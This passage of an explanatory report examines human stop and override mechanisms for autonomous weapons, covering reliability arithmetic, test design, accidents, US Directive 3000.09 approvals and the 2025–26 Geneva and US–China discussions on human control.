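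The statement rules out leaving the decision to a machine, but it doesn't specify how many humans must agree, how much time they need or how either country could verify the other's compliance. A president acting alone would satisfy it, and so would a British commander acting on a letter. Whether Perimeter would satisfy it depends on what its officers were free to decide.

In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding between Trump and Xi. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Bessent also said humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, which is a much stricter rule. The first rule would allow a commander who approved an offensive to leave thousands of drones to choose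 their own targets.

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

The separation of stop and fire rights carries over well to autonomous weapons, especially the rule for a lone control centre. If a drone station loses contact with the others that could object to its orders, it could likewise lose its firing keys but keep its stop keys. Voting among separate stations is also useful for decisions that affect many weapons, such as switching a whole force from control by consent to control by veto.

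Armed forces should also copy the way the Air Force tests its backup. For a simulated launch, technicians isolate the test silos and load them with test codes, and a different team inspects the work. After the aircraft sends its first command, the testers check every other silo to confirm that none responded. If one did, they must find and correct the cause before continuing. Testers of a backup stop for drones should confirm that the backup stops the right weapons and no others.

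The long record of the Minuteman force is better evidence that the missiles won't be launched without authorisation than that they will launch when ordered. The United States has had no known unauthorised launch in more than 60 years. But no president has ever ordered a real attack with these missiles, so only tests indicate whether enough of them would launch.

Much else about nuclear launch control transfers badly to autonomous weapons. The United States has about 400 Minuteman missiles, whereas an army may own 100,000 small munitions. If each munition has a one-in-a-million chance of making an unauthorised attack during its lifetime, the chance of at least one such attack is about 10%. Matching the nuclear standard of one in a billion would reduce this to 0.01%, but no army could test a cheap drone thoroughly enough to prove that it met the standard.

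The missiles also stay in place, so the Air Force can connect them to control centres with buried cables, guard them and send a technician to switch them off. None of this is possible with a munition in flight. Minuteman's controls end at launch, so they provide no model for stopping a weapon on its way to the target.

The one-vote timer allows at least 30 minutes for an objection, while the munition's dive lasts 20 seconds. Two stations could vote on a search area before launch, but they would rarely have time to vote on whether to strike a particular truck.

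Cost may be the hardest difference to overcome. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of $946 billion to operate and modernise American nuclear forces over ten years. With about 3,700 warheads in the stockpile, that is roughly $26 million per warhead per year. Most of it pays for missiles, submarines and bombers, but the Congressional Research Service also reports an estimate that the president's command depends on some 250 separate systems. If only 1% of the total went on control, that would be about $256,000 per warhead per year, more than many small munitions cost to buy. An army can afford quorums and independent backups at a headquarters that commands thousands of munitions, but each munition will have to rely on a cheap receiver and a simple stop function.

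## Testing and approving an override hierarchy

Before an armed force uses a finished hierarchy, someone has to judge whether its stops work often enough. For a stop to save the family in the car, the operator must notice them, the link must be available, the munition must accept the command, and the command must arrive in time. With illustrative figures for those four steps, the chance that a stop succeeds is

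0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 0.68

Nearly a third of justified stops fail, although no single step fails more than one time in five.

### Where to spend the money

The table shows how the overall figure changes if engineers improve one step and leave the others alone.

| Step | Works now | Overall, if half its failures disappear | Overall, if it never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 90% | 71% | 75% |
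| Link is available | 95% | 69% | 71% |
| Munition accepts the command | 99% | 68% | 68% |
| Stop arrives in time | 80% | 76% | 85% |

Perfecting the third step would add less than one percentage point, yet a programme may spend heavily on it because engineers can specify and test a cryptographic check more easily than a person's reaction time. The money is better spent on the weakest step, mainly because that step has the most room to improve, but price matters too. If slowing the dive costs twenty times as much as a better alarm on the operator's screen, the alarm may be the better purchase even though it helps less.

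Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the exact overall rate only if testers measure each step on the cases that got through the earlier ones. Averaging each step over all attacks can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose that half of all attacks are quiet and half are hectic. Operators notice the car 99% of the time in quiet attacks and 81% in hectic ones, and their stops arrive in time in 96% and 64% of cases. The averages are still 90% and 80%, and the overall success rate hardly changes, at 69%. But stops succeed 89% of the time in quiet attacks and only 49% in hectic ones. A commander who expects a hectic battle should plan on the 49% rate.

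### What trials can prove

Suppose testers order 300 stops and every one works. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* independent trials without a failure show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

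One failure raises the number of trials needed for the same claim from about 300 to about 470. If engineers then fix the fault, the count should start again, because the earlier successes belong to a different design. Testing cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. Showing that stops fail less than once in a million would take about three million dives without a failure, or nearly two years of continuous diving at 20 seconds per dive.

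The result holds only for the conditions tested. Three hundred successes over a desert, with rested operators and no jamming, are weak evidence of how the override will perform over a town at night. If the testers divide the 300 trials equally among five conditions, each set of 60 successes supports only the claim that the failure rate in that condition is below about 5%. The trials must also be independent, because repeating one scripted dive 300 times on the same software is closer to running one trial than 300.

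Simulators can run millions of cases, but they cover only the faults that someone thought to include. They are most useful for testing long sequences of commands. Testing radios, airframes and people requires real flights with inert warheads.

### Five trials to run

| Trial | How to run it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting commands | Send permissions, stops and attempts to clear stops from every channel, in random order and with random delays | An attack while a stop is in force, or one that begins because someone cleared a stop |
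| Handover | Change stations in mid-dive, lose some of the messages, then send commands from the old station | Two stations in control, or none, or a stop that disappears |
| Jamming | Cut the link at each stage of the mission, restore it, and replay old commands | Anything other than the chosen default, or an attack that resumes by itself |
| Stop at the last moment | Send stops later and later in the dive, at different speeds and in different winds | A stop that fails before the operator's countdown runs out |
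| Software update | Repeat the other four after each change, and cut the power halfway through an update | Any change in behaviour that the engineers did not intend |

None of these shows whether an operator will notice the car. To test that, testers need crews who don't know whether or when a civilian vehicle will appear. An operator who expects a car in every trial will score far better than one in the sixth hour of a shift.

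A busy force is most likely to skip the tests that should follow a software update. Under Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense must test software changes to confirm that they have not degraded "critical safety features", and look for new operating states, such as a new way of behaving after the link drops. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. But officials must also confirm before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly when it misbehaves. A unit that changes its target-recognition program every week can't fly 300 dives to test each version. Keeping the stop function on a separate processor makes frequent updates easier to test, because the weekly changes then leave most of that function untouched and fewer trials may be enough.

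### Accidents with drone boats and an anti-aircraft gun

Two accidents in the summer of 2025 show how control failures can occur between different companies' systems. In August, Reuters reported that a US Navy drone boat had stalled during a test off California. While officials worked on a software fault, a second drone boat from another maker hit the first and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical treatment.

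A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one anonymous source. The most important questions for a tester remain open in the public accounts: whether anybody sent a stop command, and whether one would have worked on either boat. The accidents also suggest two cases that a test plan could easily miss: a weapon that its crew believes is inactive, and a weapon that has stopped in the path of another.

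A worse accident happened at Lohatlha in South Africa in October 2007, when a computer-assisted anti-aircraft gun swung round during an exercise and fired along a line of other guns. Nine soldiers died and more than a dozen were injured. Early reports suggested a software fault, and writers on autonomous weapons still cite the accident as an example of one, but the official inquiry blamed a broken pin in the mechanism that turns the gun. Public accounts are less clear about why maintenance had not found the fault.

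If the inquiry was right, better software might not have helped, and the burst ended before anyone could have intervened. Physically blocking the gun's swing or keeping the soldiers out of its reach might have saved them. Testers should therefore break parts on purpose, including parts that have nothing to do with the computer, and check where the weapon then points.

### A score for human control

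Approving officials may prefer a single score to a pile of test results. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose one for state-run cyber weapons that choose their own targets. It combines five ratings between 0 and 1:

score = 0.25*U* + 0.25*P* + 0.30*O* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*A*

*U* rates how well the state understands the weapon, *P* how well it can predict the weapon's targets, *O* whether it can override the weapon, *T* how much time it has to do so, and *A* whether it can audit the weapon's actions afterwards. Override has the largest weight. The pass mark is

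0.70*π* + 0.30(1 − 1/*R*)

where *π* is the chance that the likeliest civilian target is in fact civilian, and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. With *π* = 0.85 and *R* = 15, the pass mark is 0.875.

Suppose the imaginary munition gets full marks for everything except time. An operator can always send a stop, but *T* is 0 because the harm becomes irreversible as soon as it becomes visible. The total is 0.90, so the munition passes even though nobody can ever stop it in time. It passes because addition lets a strength in one area make up for a fatal weakness in another. Multiplying the chances of success would have given zero.

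Nayak and colleagues recognise that a weapon with an override rating of only 0.60 scores 0.88 if everything else is perfect, so they also require each rating to reach a minimum, about 0.93 for override and 0.85 for the others. The munition fails this test, but so, probably, would almost any weapon that attacks within seconds, including a ship's defensive gun, because full marks for time require hours of warning. The scale would need rebuilding before anyone used it on physical weapons.

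The pass mark is also doubtful. Nayak and colleagues call their weights and parameters illustrative, and nobody has yet asked a panel of experts to set them. The law of war requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so no score could justify attacking someone who is 85% likely to be a civilian.

The scheme is better at identifying poor control than certifying good control. All 11 real cyber operations that Nayak and colleagues rated failed by a wide margin, including the attack on Viasat's modems, which scored 0.24. Only a hypothetical, well-governed defensive system passed, with 0.91. When a language model applied the same criteria in three runs, all 11 operations failed again, but the hypothetical system also failed, scoring between 0.80 and 0.82. Officials could use the five ratings as a checklist, set a minimum for each that suits the weapon, and leave out the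 total score.

### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state doesn't have to publish the result, and no international body checks it. The United States is not a party to the protocol and reviews its weapons under its own rules.

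Reviewers assess whether forces can use a weapon lawfully. They do not directly assess how good its override is, but lawful use may depend on the override, especially if the weapon spends hours searching for targets. Reviewers therefore need the trial results and a list of the conditions that the testers left out.

Reviewers also need criteria. Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research staff, lists five for meaningful human control: understanding the system, predictability, monitoring with a possibility to intervene, effective means of intervention, and someone who bears responsibility. It makes sense to list effective intervention separately, because an operator may have a stop button that works only 68% of the time. The paper treats lost links and swarms as special cases, and reviewers should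 do the same.

### Two approvals under Directive 3000.09

American autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials as well as lawyers, unless an exemption applies. The U.S. Department of Defense requires two rounds.

| Stage | Who must approve | Main checks that concern overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows appropriate human judgment and limits the time and area of an attack, test plans exist, and lawyers have done a preliminary review |
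| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Tests cover realistic conditions and enemy action, operators have clear procedures for switching functions off, and lawyers have finished their review |

The directive sets no minimum success rate for stopping a weapon, so two weapons with very different records could both pass. It requires officials to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still letting the weapon do its job. It also makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on thresholds for risk and reliability.

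Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

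The imaginary munition is exempt if its operator must choose every truck. If it also has a mode that lets it attack any truck of a given model, it needs both approvals, even if commanders intend to use that mode rarely. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

The defensive exemptions cover the weapons whose operators have the least time to correct a mistake. They are understandable, since a crew under missile attack needs a fast weapon and usually has a switch within reach. But a Patriot battery guarding a base would probably qualify, and Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003. An exempt weapon still needs testing and a legal review, but the senior officials do not have to examine the results. Those officials could at least require the crew to show, in an unannounced trial, how often it stops an attack on a friendly aircraft.

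The directive requires new approvals for a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved, but it does not define the phrase. Under control by veto, an update that lets the commander cancel the safety officer's stops creates a new right to fire, even though it might look minor to a programmer. Armed forces should therefore treat every change to the precedence rules as substantial.

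Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply these rules. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has used the directive or which weapons have gone through the process.

### The rewrite and the proposals in Congress

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 allowed 90 days for updating the directive, and that period ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text, so anyone who needs an approval should first check which version is in force. The memorandum also calls for annual reviews of the directive to keep up with AI.

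Yearly revision makes sense for test methods, which become outdated quickly. It is riskier for the approval rules, because programme managers who dislike them can wait for the next version. DefenseScoop reported that Senator Gallego, in his June letter to Hegseth, also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which leads much of the Pentagon's work on such weapons, had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm in development and testing. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June.

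Congress could write some of the safeguards into law so that the Pentagon can't revise them. The Senate committee draft of 2026 would do this for the operator's ability to intervene. But requiring an override doesn't ensure that it works, and a munition whose override fails a third of the time might still comply. The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed to Congress has a similar gap, because it covers the time to make a decision but not the time the command takes to reach the weapon. A stronger law would require the Pentagon to measure the whole chain under battle conditions and report the success rate to Congress, in secret if necessary.

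### The Geneva talks

International rules are further off. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a text.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, contained several measures that bear directly on overrides. States should:

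- make sure that people can deactivate the weapons "in a timely manner", or build in ways for the weapons to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves, or both;
- make sure that the weapons cannot significantly change their mission parameters without human intervention;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- test the weapons, including with realistic simulations, and review changes that significantly affect how they choose and attack targets.

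The wording on deactivation is weaker than it looks, because a munition with a self-destruct timer and no radio would satisfy it even though nobody could call off an attack. A better text would require that a human be able to stop weapons that search for hours, but exempt missiles that fly for only a minute.

In the session that began on 31 August 2026, states debated a proposal that humans keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Singapore objected that air defence leaves only seconds, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Israel argued that people can exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate, without continuous supervision. Canada did not want the listed measures to be cumulative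 obligations.

Singapore's objection is sound for a ship's gun during a missile attack but not for a munition that circles for hours. The Red Cross was more flexible than its general call for supervision might suggest. Its delegate said that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects, not necessarily the weapon itself, but that states must not treat the listed measures as optional.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the summer draft for requiring tests in "realistic and variable" environments, but criticised it for dropping a rule that would have limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The rule would have made overrides less critical, because fewer targets would change status after launch. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon,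 whereas a tank remains a military object.

The experts adopted their report on 4 September, replacing the earlier drafts. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls the report heavily watered down. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, likewise reports that wording on human control and protection had been removed.

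The report's definition of an autonomous weapon could still widen national reviews. It covers weapons and "technological components operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that a sensor or an analysis program might now need an Article 36 review merely because it can feed information to such a weapon, though it isn't clear that states intended this. The wider scope would be useful for override hierarchies, since a fault in a shared sensor can mislead everyone who might order a stop. But it would be hard to apply to a network whose parts change from one mission to the next.

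The convention's member states met in November to decide what to do with the report. Jurist reported that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Løvold describes how the text changed during the last night. At about 2 a.m. it would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

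On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Its Swiss president called this a significant step forward. Løvold thinks states that want real limits will have to pursue them elsewhere. That is probably right about a treaty, because the states that blocked the mandate can also block the result. The experts could still agree on voluntary methods for testing stop mechanisms, which would require less trust than a ban and would help armies that want their own weapons to obey them.

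### What Washington and Beijing said

Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen the same month. Afterwards Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, which called for keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included the broader agreement Treasury Secretary Bessent had described.

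These remarks are harder to apply than even the weakened Geneva drafts, which mention time limits and deactivation. A government could launch a munition that operates for nine hours with no radio, point to the officer who pressed the launch button, and claim that a human had been in control.
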